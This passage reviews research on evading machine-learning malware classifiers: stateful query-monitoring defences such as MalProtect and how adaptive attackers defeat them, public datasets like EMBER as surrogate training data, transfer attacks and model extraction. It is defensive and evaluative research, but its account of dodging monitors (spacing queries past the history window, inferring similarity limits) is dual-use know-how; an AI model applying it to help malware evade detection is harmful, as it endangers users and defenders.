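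It is unclear how far these savings carry over to malware. An image attack can approach the boundary from the harmless side in tiny steps, but a program allows only certain changes. Many malware attacks also start from a detected file and stop at the first benign verdict, so every query except the last is flagged. A file that evades the target on the 20th query has drawn 19 flags. For such attacks, the total number of queries is nearly as informative as the number of flags. Attacks that use scores are similar, according to Debenedetti and colleagues, because they usually begin at the flagged input and move gradually away from it.

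### Watching the sequence

A defender who looks only at flagged files misses the attacker's queries that received benign verdicts. A stateful defence keeps a history of queries and looks for signs of an attack in the sequence. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed such a defence for image classifiers, on the grounds that an attacker who refines an input has to submit many similar versions of it.

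Similarity between queries is not reliable evidence of an attack on its own. Harmless queries can also resemble each other, as *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) notes. A software developer who checks every new build of a program would look much like an attacker. Attackers can also adjust the size and direction of their changes to stay just outside the similarity limit. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper bounds on the detection rates of a general class of these defences and analyses the trade-off between detection and false positives.

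MalProtect, a defence that Rashid and Such designed for malware classifiers, represents each query as a list of features, each marked present or absent. Rashid and Such call it the first stateful defence in this field, but *IIoT Deep Malware Threat Hunting* (Esmaeili, Azmoodeh and colleagues, 2022) had already proposed a history-based defence for a malware classifier.

| Measure | Compared with | Attack it should reveal |
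|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest earlier query | The average distance between training samples | Repeated small changes to one file |
| Most features shared with an earlier query | The average overlap between training samples | Added material that makes related files look different, although the malicious core remains |
| Number of features present | The training average and, separately, the query history | Adding many harmless features at once |
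| Reconstruction error | The training maximum and, separately, the query history | Unusual combinations of features |

The reconstruction error comes from an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. It usually does worse on inputs unlike those in its training data. For the distance measure, suppose the new query differs from its nearest predecessor in 5 features and training samples differ in 50 on average. The score is then

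(50 − 5) / 50 = 0.9

which suggests an attack. A small trained model combines the scores and decides whether an attack is under way. If so, MalProtect returns "malicious" without consulting the classifier. The attacker sees an ordinary rejection and may not realise that the answers have stopped depending on the file. MalProtect pools the queries of all users, so spreading an attack over several accounts doesn't hide it.

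### MalProtect's results and its weak points

Rashid and Such tested MalProtect on two Android datasets, AndroZoo and DREBIN, and on SLEIPNIR, a Windows dataset of API calls extracted from PE files. They used about 230 malware samples from each dataset for the attacks, and added MalProtect to six classifiers that already had other defences. An attacker who saw only labels and knew little about the features evaded MalProtect at most about 18% of the time. The table shows how often the gray-box attacker, who has the training data, evaded MalProtect and three older stateful defences.

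| Dataset | No monitoring | MalProtect | Distance only | PRADA | Stateful Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroZoo | 84% | 13% | 57.5% | 46.9% | 37.5% |
| SLEIPNIR | 94% | 5% | 43.8% | 19.3% | 50.3% |
| DREBIN | 91% | 6% | 71.3% | 62% | 69.9% |

Rashid and Such describe the figures without monitoring as peaks and those for the older defences as averages, so the columns are only roughly comparable, but the gap between MalProtect and the others is still large. MalProtect needed about six queries to detect the gray-box attack on AndroZoo and SLEIPNIR and about two on DREBIN.

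Rashid and Such also tested MalProtect against an attacker who knows everything about it. This attacker made fewer changes per query and removed some features each time, so that successive files looked less alike. Evasion did not rise significantly and in some cases fell, probably because the attacker removed features that had helped the file look benign. The result is encouraging, but it covers one strategy against one type of classifier. The test used only Android data because the Windows dataset doesn't allow features to be removed. All the attacks took place in the feature space.

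A further weakness is that MalProtect kept only the latest 10,000 queries in these tests. A service that receives a million files a day would fill that history in about 14 minutes, so if an attacker waited an hour between queries, each one would be gone from the history before the next arrived. Rashid and Such consider spaced-out attacks less practical because the attacker would have to know the size of the history, but an attacker who didn't know it could wait longer than necessary. The defender could keep more queries, but each check would take longer. Checking one query against 10,000 others took up to about 0.4 seconds on the Windows data, and the time grows in proportion to the history, so checking a file against a full day of a million queries would take about 40 seconds without a faster search.

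The false alarm rate is also hard to judge from these tests. Rashid and Such report that MalProtect added few false alarms to those of the underlying classifier, but at least 10% of the queries in that experiment were adversarial, and they did not test traffic without attacks. A vendor would want to know how often MalProtect raises false alarms in an ordinary week, since each one gives a customer a wrong verdict.

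### Attackers who adapt to monitoring

Outside malware detection, attackers who know about a stateful defence have done much better. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) introduced an attack that first infers how the defence works from the target's answers. According to a University of Michigan summary, the attack infers details including the defence's memory and its similarity limits, then chooses later queries to stay within them. Success against prominent stateful defences rose from near 0% to nearly 100%. If the same approach worked on MalProtect, the attacker wouldn't need to know the size of its query history in advance.

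Tests from June 2026, also on images, gave mixed results. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) proposes a defence that also tracks how the classifier's confidence values change over a sequence of queries. It detected up to 100% of the adversarial queries from four attacks, with a false-positive rate of at most 6%, and resisted the adaptive attack from 2023. If 6% of honest customers came under suspicion, a service with 10,000 of them would have 600 wrongly suspected customers to deal with. *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Ali, Azad and colleagues, 2026) presents a new adaptive attack that substantially reduced the detection rates of several defences. Randomly cropping and resizing the images lowered the attack's success by up to 26.5%.

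A test on Windows malware gives another reason to doubt defences that rely on similarity. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2024) tested its attack, MalGuise, against three defences that use fuzzy hashes, short digests that stay similar when files are similar. The defences compared each modified file with a database that contained the original malware. More than half of the attacks still succeeded when the defences allowed 1% false positives, and nearly all did at 0.1%. These defences compare files with known malware rather than with earlier queries, but a stateful defence would face the same difficulty if each query differed this much from the last.

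Stateful defences monitor queries, and Ali and colleagues note that they are not meant to stop zero-query attacks, in which the attacker relies entirely on transfer from a surrogate model. Preparing such an attack also raises no flags, unless the attacker queries the target to get verdicts for training the surrogate.

### Local copies, cloud services and public scanners

The price of a query depends on where the classifier runs.

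| | Limit on queries | What the vendor learns |
|---|---|---|
| Local copy of a product | The speed of the attacker's computer | Possibly nothing, if the copy works offline and sends no reports |
| Vendor's cloud service | Set by the vendor | Every file, with its time and the account that sent it |
| Public multi-scanner | Set by the scanning service | Nothing or every file, depending on what the service shares |

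Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Signature Knowledge Shielding*, note that a vendor can use query limits to make attacks on a remote service harder but can't rely on them when the attacker controls the computer that does the scanning. MalProtect has the same limitation, since an attacker could erase the query history on their own machine. But a local copy may lack parts of the product that run only on the vendor's servers, so a file that evades the copy may not evade the full system.

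Yang, Wang and colleagues tried to make each local query less informative instead. They worked with the signatures of ClamAV, an open-source antivirus scanner, and considered an attacker who wants to find the part of a file that triggers detection. They added matching rules that still flag the file as malicious after the attacker has removed the original trigger. With one setting, the average number of queries in the most efficient attack rose from 54 to 15,355, while the added rules flagged 0.09% of the files that ClamAV had considered clean.

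That is a 283-fold increase, but at ten scans per second the attacker would still finish in about 26 minutes. The extra rules already covered the 500 test files, but they matched only 1.65% of more recent malware that ClamAV detected. The threat model also assumes that the attacker can't read the rules or alter the scanner, which would be hard to guarantee for software on the attacker's own computer.

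A public multi-scanner such as VirusTotal may pass an attacker's uploaded file on to the companies behind the engines. If the target labels the file benign, its vendor could then receive the file along with other engines' "malicious" verdicts. Other people can use those verdicts too. Rashid and Such, for example, labelled their AndroZoo apps malicious if at least four VirusTotal engines had detected them. A threat model that includes a multi-scanner should state what the service shares and with whom.

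If every upload reaches the vendors, even a query that returns a benign verdict carries more risk, so c₀ rises in the cost formula and the added penalty for a flag matters less. The attack with 5,000 queries and 50 flags is the better choice against a cloud service that closes accounts, but here it would send the vendors five times as many files as the attack with 1,000 queries.

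## EMBER, VirusShare and other public datasets as stand-ins for the defender's data

An attacker who sends no queries needs data to train a surrogate model, and so does a researcher simulating that attacker. Vendors keep their training data private, so most studies of static classifiers use public collections. EMBER is the usual choice for Windows programs. *Self-Supervised Representations for Binary Program Clustering* (2026) still calls it a de facto standard, although the release it uses has no files from after 2018. How well these studies apply to a commercial product depends on how closely the public files resemble the vendor's training data.

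### What each collection holds

*EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018) describes the first release of the EMBER dataset, from the security company Endgame, which also published the 2018 successor. Elastic, which now owns Endgame, hosts both releases and archived the project's code in April 2026. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) describes the newest version. *SOREL-20M* (Harang and Rudd, 2020) presents a much larger collection from the companies Sophos and ReversingLabs, and *BODMAS* (Yang, Ciptadi and colleagues, 2021) presents a small one from the company Blue Hexagon. VirusShare is a website that gives security researchers access to live malware.

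| | Period | Size | What it shares | Benign samples | Labels | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER2017 | 2017 or earlier | 1.1 million files, 300,000 of them unlabelled | Features and hashes | 400,000 | Benign if no VirusTotal engine flags the file, malicious if more than 40 do | Open |
| EMBER2018 | 2018 or earlier | 1 million files, 200,000 of them unlabelled | Features and hashes | 400,000 | Malicious or benign, with family names from VirusTotal reports | Open |
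| EMBER2024 | September 2023 to December 2024 | 3.2 million files in six formats, 2.9 million of them PE | Features and hashes | 1.6 million | Benign if no engine flags the file on a later scan, malicious if at least five unrelated engines do | Open |
| SOREL-20M | January 2017 to April 2019 | About 19.4 million files | Features, plus disarmed malware files | 9.5 million, as features only | Several sources, including the companies' own labels | Open |
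| BODMAS | Malware from August 2019 to September 2020, benign files from 2007 to 2020 | 134,435 files | Features, plus malware files | 77,142, as features only | In-house analysis and several vendors' verdicts, about 1% by hand | Features open, malware on request |
| VirusShare | Still growing | 41.7 million files in early 2025 | Malware files | None | Family names for about 80% of files, from a separate project | By invitation, which the site can revoke |

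EMBER2018 identifies each file by its hash, a short fingerprint that doesn't reveal the file's contents. A researcher can use the hashes to find the original files on VirusTotal, about 1.1 terabytes in all according to *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints* (2021). But VirusTotal lets only paying users download malware, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* of MalwareBazaar, a free malware-sharing site. EMBER alone is therefore enough to train a surrogate on its features, but not to train a raw-byte model such as MalConv, and it contains no programs to modify.

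The two older EMBER releases also differ in how Endgame chose the files. According to *EMBER Improvements* (2019), the summary of a CAMLIS conference talk, Endgame picked the 2018 files to be harder to classify, removed the worst outliers and reduced duplication. Elastic warns researchers about this inconsistency. If a model trained on the 2017 files does worse on the 2018 files, the cause may be changes in the malware or Endgame's choice of harder files.

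### Why harmless programs are harder to share than malware

Copyright is the main obstacle to sharing benign programs. Anderson and Roth explain that it often prevents researchers from redistributing them, and that VirusTotal's terms forbid sharing files obtained there. Malware authors could presumably claim copyright too, but doing so would require them to identify themselves.

Researchers can make malware less dangerous to share by disarming it so that it doesn't run. Harang and Rudd did this to the SOREL-20M malware, and Yang (2021) says the BODMAS team does the same. According to the BODMAS website, applicants for the files must also write from a work or university address, explain their plans and agree not to pass the files on. Disarming doesn't solve the copyright problem of sharing benign programs. CrowdStrike's *EMBER2024* (2025) also mentions customers' privacy and the wish to hide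 defenders' capabilities from attackers as obstacles to publishing security data.

VirusShare distributes only malware, so researchers who use it have to find benign files elsewhere. Oliveira (2019), in *Malware Analysis Datasets*, combined VirusShare malware with programs from portableapps.com and Windows 7 system folders. A poor choice of benign files can teach a classifier the wrong distinction. Anderson and Roth discuss the Adobe Malware Classifier, whose benign training files were largely Windows components. Critics suggested that it had learned to tell Windows files from all others instead of benign files from malicious ones. Anderson and Roth found that it had extremely high false-positive rates and low detection rates on EMBER's test files.

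Copyright restricts attackers less than it restricts researchers, because attackers don't need to publish their data. Anyone can install ordinary software and extract its features in private.

### The defender's data and the attacker's data

Researchers can use a public dataset such as EMBER to train the target model, or as the attacker's proxy data for training a surrogate. Researchers who train the target on EMBER assume that a real product would respond to the attack in roughly the same way. If they train the surrogate on it, they assume that a real attacker's data would resemble the defender's about as closely as EMBER resembles the target's training data in the experiment.

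The assumption about the attacker's data can be reasonable when the one about the defender's data isn't. A surrogate trained on VirusShare and a few thousand installed programs may be close to what an amateur attacker could build, even if a target trained on EMBER is a poor model of a real product. If the target is a real product, the researcher only has to justify the assumption about the attacker's data.

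Many experiments draw both the defender's and the attacker's samples from one dataset, as Boutsikas and colleagues did with EMBER2018. The two sets then share a selection process, a labelling rule and a feature extractor, even if no file is in both. A real vendor's data and an attacker's data would probably differ in all three.

### How public data can differ from a vendor's

An attacker whose surrogate scores a file too high keeps working on a file that the target would already accept, while a score that is too low leads the attacker to release a file that the target then catches. Differences between the public dataset and the defender's data can cause both errors. To measure the effect of one difference, a researcher should vary only that difference.

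Age usually makes scores too low, because malware changes and an old surrogate fails to detect the new kinds. Yang, Ciptadi and colleagues trained a decision-tree model on EMBER's 2017 and 2018 files and tested it on each month of BODMAS. Its F1, which combines the share of malware detected with the share of alarms that are correct, was 98.62% on held-out EMBER files and 92.14% on the BODMAS files from September 2020.

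A model trained only on BODMAS files from before October 2019, about 22,300 files by the BODMAS paper's monthly counts, beat the EMBER model in every later month. This suggests a small, recent collection can be a better proxy than a large, old one. However, the training files came from the same company as the test files, so their age may not be the only reason. Training on the early months of one collection and testing on its later months would isolate the effect of age.

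A model can also miss more malware from families absent from its training data, though the size of the gap varies widely. The model trained on the first month of BODMAS missed 3.39% of the October 2019 malware from families it had seen, and 43.04% from families it hadn't. By July 2020 the two rates were much closer, at 5.16% and 6.80%. A surrogate that misses a family gives its files low scores, so an attacker may conclude that those files need no further changes. Researchers can check for this by reporting separate miss rates for families that the two collections share and families that they don't.

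The family names in public datasets need checking before use. Yang, Ciptadi and colleagues found 8,417 EMBER files in a family called "high", apparently because software had misread the verdict "Malicious (High Confidence)". Family sizes also vary widely. In EMBER2024, 12 families make up 34% of the malware in the training and test sets, while 3,124 families have five files or fewer. A surrogate trained on a random sample of such data learns a lot about a few families but almost nothing about most of them.

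A surrogate whose benign files mostly came from Windows may score other harmless programs too high and malware that resembles a Windows component too low. Researchers can test for this by setting the threshold on benign files from one source and counting false alarms on benign files from another. Yang, Ciptadi and colleagues did so with a decision-tree model that Harang and Rudd had trained on SOREL-20M. At a threshold that gave 0.1% false positives on SOREL-20M's validation files, the model flagged 4.82% of the benign BODMAS files from February 2020. The EMBER model, with its threshold set the same way on EMBER files, flagged 0.07% of them. In most other months, both models had false positive rates close to or below 0.1%.

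The labelling rule determines which difficult files a surrogate is trained on. A file flagged by 12 unrelated engines is malicious under EMBER2024's rule but gets neither label under EMBER2017's. Anderson and Roth acknowledge that their strict rule makes EMBER2017 relatively easy to classify. A surrogate trained on such clear cases is likely to be least reliable on ambiguous files, which are what an attacker produces near the threshold. Since EMBER2024 records the share of engines that flagged each file, a researcher could apply a stricter rule, retrain the surrogate and compare the two versions' scores on the same test files.

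Class balance shifts all the scores up or down. EMBER's labelled files are half malware and half benign. In SOREL-20M, malware makes up 60% of the suggested training set but only 32% of the test set. As of March 2020, only about a third of the files uploaded to VirusTotal triggered any engine, according to MalwareBazaar. Suppose a surrogate trained on balanced data gives a file an accurate probability of 0.62. In data with two benign files for every malicious one, the odds would halve:

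0.62 / 0.38 ≈ 1.63, and 1.63 / 2 ≈ 0.82, which is a probability of about 0.45

The surrogate would then score files higher than a target trained on the second kind of data would. The files would still rank in the same order, so an attacker who only compares variants would lose little. Researchers can measure the shift by resampling the training data and retraining the model.

Different feature versions can cause errors even when the files are identical. EMBER's version 2 produces 2,381 numbers per file and version 3, introduced with EMBER2024, produces 2,568, so a model built for one can't use the other. Version 2 also relies on the LIEF library to parse files, and Elastic warns that a model trained on features from one LIEF release gives unpredictable results on features from another. EMBER2018 depends on an old release that needs a version of Python CrowdStrike describes as outdated and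 unsupported. An attacker who uses a newer LIEF could get wrong scores from their surrogate. Scoring the same files with features from both releases would show how much the scores change. Copies of a dataset can also differ. For example, Hugging Face hosts a cleaned version of BODMAS with 2,326 features.

Duplicates make a surrogate look better than it is. If the attacker and the defender train on the same file, their models will probably agree about it, but that is weak evidence that they will agree about new files. Yang, Ciptadi and colleagues combined the two older EMBER releases and removed duplicates, which left 2.05 million samples, about 50,000 fewer than the two releases' total. Their counts by class suggest that nearly all of the duplicates were benign.

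Ordinary hashes identify only exact copies, so Joyce and colleagues used a fuzzy hash called TLSH to find near-copies in EMBER2024. They compared only files from the same week, so a program from August 2024 in the training set could still have a near-copy from October in the test set. A researcher could remove such pairs and measure accuracy again.

### Training on one collection and testing on another

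Cross-dataset tests show the combined effect of these differences. In *Machine Learning Transferability for Malware Detection*, Vieira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) trained decision-tree models on EMBER and BODMAS together, then tested them on SOREL-20M's test set and three other collections. TRITIUM contains about 37,000 files and covers threats from 2022. INFERNO contains 1,432 malicious files built with tools that security testers use, and the same number of benign files. ERMDS contains many deliberately obfuscated programs.

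All of these use EMBER's version 2 features, so the feature version should not explain the results. The table gives detection rates for the type of model that did best on EMBER and BODMAS. The model used the 384 most useful features.

| Test files | Detection at 1% false positives | Detection at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| EMBER and BODMAS, held back from training | 97.50% | 91.25% |
| TRITIUM | 96.28% | 81.10% |
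| INFERNO | 86.47% | 81.91% |
| SOREL-20M | 35.46% | 14.78% |
| ERMDS | 9.36% | 2.97% |

The drop on SOREL-20M is surprising because its test files date from early 2019, between the EMBER and BODMAS files. Performance dropped far less on TRITIUM, whose files are years newer and, according to its GitHub page, include about 14,000 samples from malware families that don't appear in BODMAS. Vieira and colleagues attribute the drops on SOREL-20M and ERMDS to changes over time, differences between the collections and obfuscation. They didn't test these explanations separately, and time seems an unlikely main cause of the drop on SOREL-20M. It is also unclear which EMBER release they used, because they call it EMBER-2018 but give the size of the 2017 release.

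When Vieira and colleagues added ERMDS to the training set, detection on SOREL-20M at a 1% false positive rate fell to 6.04%, while detection on TRITIUM barely changed, at 95.96%. An attacker who adds another public dataset to a surrogate's training data could therefore make the surrogate a worse match for the target.

Results were much better in the other direction. The decision-tree model trained on SOREL-20M had an F1 of at least 95.70% in every month of BODMAS. One possible explanation is that a collection of nearly 20 million files covers most of what a smaller one contains, but not the reverse. If so, an attacker with EMBER who faces a vendor with far more data is in the worse position. But the two studies differ in their features, thresholds and measures, so this comparison is only suggestive.

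F1 can also be high for a model that barely separates malware from benign files. This can happen when the collection is mostly malware and the model labels nearly everything malicious. On ERMDS, the model in the table had an F1 of 83.73% but an AUC of only 55.03%. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious file gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

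### Files that antivirus products missed at first

Antivirus engines already recognise most public malware. Joyce and colleagues also wanted harder cases, so they collected 6,315 files that no engine on VirusTotal detected at first but that at least five unrelated engines flagged on a scan 30 or more days later. They called this the challenge set and kept it out of both training and testing.

Joyce and colleagues report that their classifiers performed poorly on the challenge files. For a model trained on all the PE files, the area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.9983 on the ordinary test set to 0.6354 on the challenge set. However, this measure depends on the proportion of malware. The ordinary test set was half malware, while the challenge set combined 4,844 malicious PE files with 270,000 benign ones, making it less than 2% malware. Random guessing would score about 0.5 on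 the ordinary test set and 0.02 on the challenge set.

The proportion of malware doesn't affect AUC, which fell from 0.9982 to 0.9661. The chance that a randomly chosen malicious file scored below a randomly chosen benign one therefore rose about 19-fold, from 0.18% to 3.39%. The challenge files are harder to classify, though by less than the precision-recall figures suggest.

The challenge files also seem harder to detect than malware from new families. Joyce and colleagues tested a model trained on all six file formats on 2,709 files from 75 families absent from its training data, along with 303,000 benign files. The area under the precision-recall curve was 0.8992. With the same benign files and the whole challenge set, it was 0.5722, even though the larger number of malicious files should have made a high value easier to reach. Some challenge files date from the same weeks as the training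 data, so the model may have learned from related malware.

The challenge set also points to a weakness in the labels. A malicious file that every engine still missed on the later scan would count as benign under EMBER2024's rule. A surrogate trained on that label would learn to accept similar files. The target could reject them if the vendor's analysts had examined the original file by hand, and the attacker would discover this only after releasing the malware.

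### "The attacker can download EMBER, so the attacker knows the training data"

If the target was trained on EMBER, the attacker can get the same feature vectors and labels, along with the code for the benchmark model. In the notation of *Wild Patterns*, the attacker has D, the defender's actual training data. Elastic also distributes a trained benchmark model. If the target is that exact model, the attacker has its parameters too, and the setting is white-box.

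Against a commercial product, an attacker with EMBER has only D̂, a substitute of unknown quality for the vendor's training data. *Exploring Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) reports that vendors typically buy large volumes of files from platforms where anyone can submit samples and antivirus engines supply the labels. Vendors may then add small sets of their own vetted files. EMBER's labels come from a similar process, so its files could resemble the purchased part of a vendor's data.

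Commercial models train on tens to hundreds of millions of samples, according to Harang and Rudd. If a vendor with 100 million samples had included all 600,000 labelled training samples from EMBER2018, they would make up only 0.6% of its data. A current product has presumably also trained on many files newer than 2018. CrowdStrike says EMBER helped advance detection in its Falcon product, but doesn't say that it trained Falcon on EMBER.

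Detecting EMBER's malware wouldn't show that a product had trained on it. More than 40 engines had already flagged each malicious file in the 2017 release, so a product could recognise these files by their signatures without having trained on any of them. A vendor could check for overlap directly by comparing EMBER's hashes with those of its own training files. An outside researcher could measure how often the surrogate and the product agree on recent files, but agreement would be evidence only that the models behave alike, not that they learned from the same data.

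A serious attacker may also have better data than EMBER. Joyce and colleagues published the code they used to select, label and download files, so an attacker with paid access to VirusTotal could build a much more recent collection. MalwareBazaar offers unlimited malware downloads for free. An attacker could even buy data from the same platforms as the vendor. A study that uses EMBER as proxy data for an attack on a product should therefore describe the attacker as having public samples from 2018 or earlier, and repeat the test with newer data before drawing conclusions about attackers with better data.

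## Surrogate models and how far their results carry over

An attacker can train a surrogate model on proxy data, alter a malicious file until the surrogate labels it benign, and then send the file to the target classifier. The attack transfers if the target also labels the file benign.

Studies of transfer report different percentages. Suppose an attacker starts with 1,000 malicious files that the target detects. For 600 of them, the attacker finds a version that evades the surrogate, and 150 of these versions also evade the target. The evasion rate against the surrogate is 60%, the transfer rate is 150/600 = 25%, and the evasion rate against the target is 150/1,000 = 15%. A reader who sees only the 25% might think that a quarter of the attacker's malware evades the target.

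### Independent labels and the target's own answers

Training a surrogate requires labels as well as files. The attacker can take the labels from an independent source, such as VirusTotal or a public dataset, without contacting the target during preparation. Huang and colleagues appear to have trained their surrogates this way. Alternatively, the attacker can submit the files to the target and use its verdicts as labels, which is a form of model extraction.

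The target's labels differ from independent labels wherever the target makes mistakes. If the target wrongly labels 50 of the attacker's 1,000 malicious files benign, a surrogate trained on independent labels learns that these 50 files are malicious, while one trained on the target's answers learns to repeat the mistakes. The attacker wants the mistakes repeated, because evasion depends on finding files that the target gets wrong. Ali and Eshete (2020), in *Best-Effort Adversarial Approximation of Black-Box Malware Classifiers*, considered dropping or correcting such labels but kept them, because they wanted to copy the target, not build a good malware detector.

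### PDFrate with the original and the substitute training data

Šrndić and Laskov tested surrogates with independent labels against PDFrate, a service they did not control. PDFrate offered three models, and they attacked the one whose training data they could obtain, 5,000 benign and 5,000 malicious files from the public Contagio collection. To simulate an attacker without this data, they gathered a second set of the same size, with malicious PDFs from VirusTotal uploads in March 2012 and benign ones from web searches. They removed four files that were also in the Contagio set.

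The attacks started from 100 malicious PDFs in PDFrate's own training set, and PDFrate gave all but three of them a score of 100%. The attacker could compute 135 of the 202 features and change 68 of them, but could only increase 33 of those 68.

Šrndić and Laskov used two methods. The imitation method makes a malicious file's features resemble those of a benign file. They tried 30 benign files for each malicious one and submitted only the version that scored best on the surrogate. The gradient method follows the slope of the surrogate's output towards "benign" while staying close to feature values common among benign files. It works on a support vector machine but not on a random forest, the type of model PDFrate uses. The table gives the median PDFrate score of the altered files.

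| Surrogate and method | Surrogate trained on the gathered data | Surrogate trained on PDFrate's data |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, gradient | 34% | 29% |
| Random forest, imitation | 37% | 28% |

The least successful attack combined the support vector machine, the gathered data and the imitation method, and its median score was 42%. The attacker who knew only some of the features therefore achieved most of the reduction from 100%, and the original training data lowered the median by another 5 to 9 points. With a threshold of 50%, at least three quarters of the files would have evaded PDFrate in every attack except the least successful one. The analysis service Wepawet confirmed that the altered files were still malicious.

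These results are surprising because one of the surrogates classified PDFrate's files very poorly. The support vector machine trained on the gathered data was 99.5% accurate on that data but only 61% accurate on PDFrate's training data, where guessing would give 50%. A support vector machine trained on PDFrate's data, by contrast, was 98.5% accurate on the gathered files. Of these figures, a real attacker would have seen only the 99.5%. The weak surrogate labelled more than a quarter of the 100 malicious files benign before the attack began, yet the gradient attack prepared on it still brought the median down to 34%.

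A surrogate that misclassifies files can still correctly predict which changes make a file look more benign. The gradient method also used information besides the surrogate's output, since it steered towards feature values that are common in benign files.

The support vector machine's 34% may be better than a real attacker could achieve, because Šrndić and Laskov scaled its features with averages and standard deviations from PDFrate's training set, apparently even when the simulated attacker wasn't supposed to have that set. The random forest's 37% doesn't have this problem, because this kind of scaling doesn't affect decision trees.

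### Knowing whether the attack has worked

The original training data also helped the attacker estimate how PDFrate would score the altered files. With a random forest trained on the gathered data, the files had a median score of about 18% on the attacker's own model and 37% on PDFrate. With one trained on PDFrate's data, the medians were 29% and 28%.

Suppose an organisation using PDFrate sets its threshold at 30%. The attacker with the gathered data sees a median score of 18% and expects most of the files to get through, but PDFrate scores more than half of them above the threshold. The attacker with the original data sees a median of 29% and correctly expects slightly more than half to get through. The original training data therefore improved the attack by 9 points and removed a 19-point error in the attacker's estimate of its success. For an attacker who can submit only one file, the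 better estimate may be more useful than the lower score.

Part of that error probably comes from how the attacker chose the files. The lowest of 30 scores on a surrogate is low partly because the file really looks benign and partly because the surrogate happens to score it too low. The second reason applies to the target only if it makes the same mistakes. Researchers can measure this effect by scoring the chosen files on another surrogate that wasn't used to choose them.

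The close match between 29% and 28% may also somewhat overstate how similar the two models' scores are. All 100 original files were in PDFrate's training set, so the attacker's copy had been trained on them too. The scores might differ more for new malware.

Defenses, too, can fail to carry over from one attack to another. PDFrate's creators proposed adding simulated evasive samples to the training data. Šrndić and Laskov confirmed that this works well against the simulated attack, but the retrained classifier was less than 10% accurate on their own imitation attack. Retraining on samples from the imitation attack restored protection against it.

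### An accurate surrogate with poor transfer

In Boutsikas and colleagues' experiment, the attacker saw no output from the target, a neural network with seven hidden layers. The surrogate was a single decision tree with at most 12 levels, trained on a random 60% of EMBER2018's test set. The two models did about equally well on ordinary files, with an F1 of 0.934 for the network and 0.916 for the tree.

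The attack treats evasion as a single-player game. Each move is a permitted change to a file's recorded features, and the attacker wins when the surrogate labels the file benign. Moves are chosen by Monte Carlo tree search, which plays random moves from a position to estimate how promising it is, then explores the promising positions further. The search favors short sequences of changes. For comparison, Boutsikas and colleagues ran a random search with up to five changes per file, the most that the tree search had needed.

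The tree search evaded the surrogate with 52.18% of the malware, according to the paper's introduction. The results section gives the figure as "over 56%", but the paper's counts of individual changes fit the lower figure better. About 8.8% then evaded the target, compared with 5.3% for the random search.

It is unclear what these last two figures are percentages of. The text describes them as shares of the changed files that had evaded the surrogate, while the caption of a chart describes them as shares of all malware. The random search beat the surrogate for less than 23% of the malware, so the two readings lead to quite different results:

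| | If they are shares of the files that evaded the surrogate | If they are shares of all malware |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search: transfer rate | 8.8% | 16.8% |
| Tree search: all malware that evaded the target | 4.6% | 8.8% |
| Random search: transfer rate | 5.3% | At least 23% |
| Random search: all malware that evaded the target | At most 1.2% | 5.3% |

On the first reading, the tree search got almost four times as much malware past the target as the random search did. On the other reading, the random search's successes transferred better, and the tree search got more malware past the target only because it had more successes to begin with. The tree search's successes transferred poorly on both readings.

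Some of these evasions may not be due to the attack. If the target had about as many misses as false alarms, its F1 of 0.934 means that it missed about 6.6% of the unmodified malware. Boutsikas and colleagues don't say whether they excluded those files.

About 71% of the tree search's successes against the surrogate came from changing only one yes/no feature. Changing one such feature can change a single decision tree's classification, whereas a neural network usually combines it with many others. Boutsikas and colleagues suspect that the surrogate's structure explains why this change was so common, so the search may have found a weakness in the tree that the target didn't have.

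Differences in training data probably do not explain the poor transfer, because both models were trained on the same collection. An attacker using data from elsewhere would face those differences as well.

Boutsikas and colleagues also only simulated their changes, so their results may not carry over to real files. PDFrate's creators simulated an attack by overwriting the most important features directly in the feature vectors, and detection fell sharply. But when Šrndić and Laskov tried to produce real PDF files with those features, the attack was largely ineffective. They could change only five of the ten most important features, and the changes also altered other features.

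### Copying a classifier from its answers

Extraction should give the attacker a surrogate closer to the target. Ali and Eshete tested this with an attacker who sees only hard labels. They used separate files to train the target, train the surrogate and compare the two, and they measured agreement, the share of files that both models label the same way.

One target was a version of MalConv trained for the study on 40,000 PE files, with an accuracy of 93%. The attacker had 16,000 other files and the target's verdicts on them. The attacker turned each file into an image and retrained the last layer of an existing image classifier, rather than guessing the target's features. The other target was the decision-tree model distributed with EMBER. Here the surrogates used the same features as the target, because EMBER doesn't include the files needed to make images.

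| Target | Surrogate | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| MalConv, raw bytes | Image classifier, colours show how random the bytes are | 88.65% |
| MalConv, raw bytes | Image classifier, colours show the byte values | 82.19% |
| MalConv, raw bytes | MalConv, raw bytes | 80.11% |
| EMBER model | Same type of decision-tree model | 97.1% |
| EMBER model | Nearest neighbours, which labels a file like the most similar known files | 89.9% |
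| EMBER model | Random forest | 87.7% |
| EMBER model | Single decision tree | 86.3% |

Ali and Eshete conclude that an attacker can copy a classifier quite closely without knowing its features. The MalConv results do show that a surrogate with different features can still reach high agreement with the target. The image classifiers agreed with the target more often than the surrogate that shared its design and input.

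But high agreement is easier to reach than it sounds. Two classifiers that are each right about 95% of the files, and whose mistakes are unrelated, agree on

0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5%

of them, although neither is a copy of the other. The comparison files for MalConv were also 83% malware. If the target was 93% accurate on both classes, it labelled about 78% of these files malicious. A "surrogate" that called every file malicious would therefore have agreed with it 78% of the time, only 2 points less than the weakest surrogate in the table.

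The 97.1% agreement for the EMBER model is far above these baselines, but it is hard to reconcile with the 88% accuracy that the paper reports for the same surrogate on validation files. A model that agrees with a 97.3% accurate target on 97.1% of files must classify at least 94.4% of them correctly. The validation files may have been harder, but Ali and Eshete don't discuss the difference.

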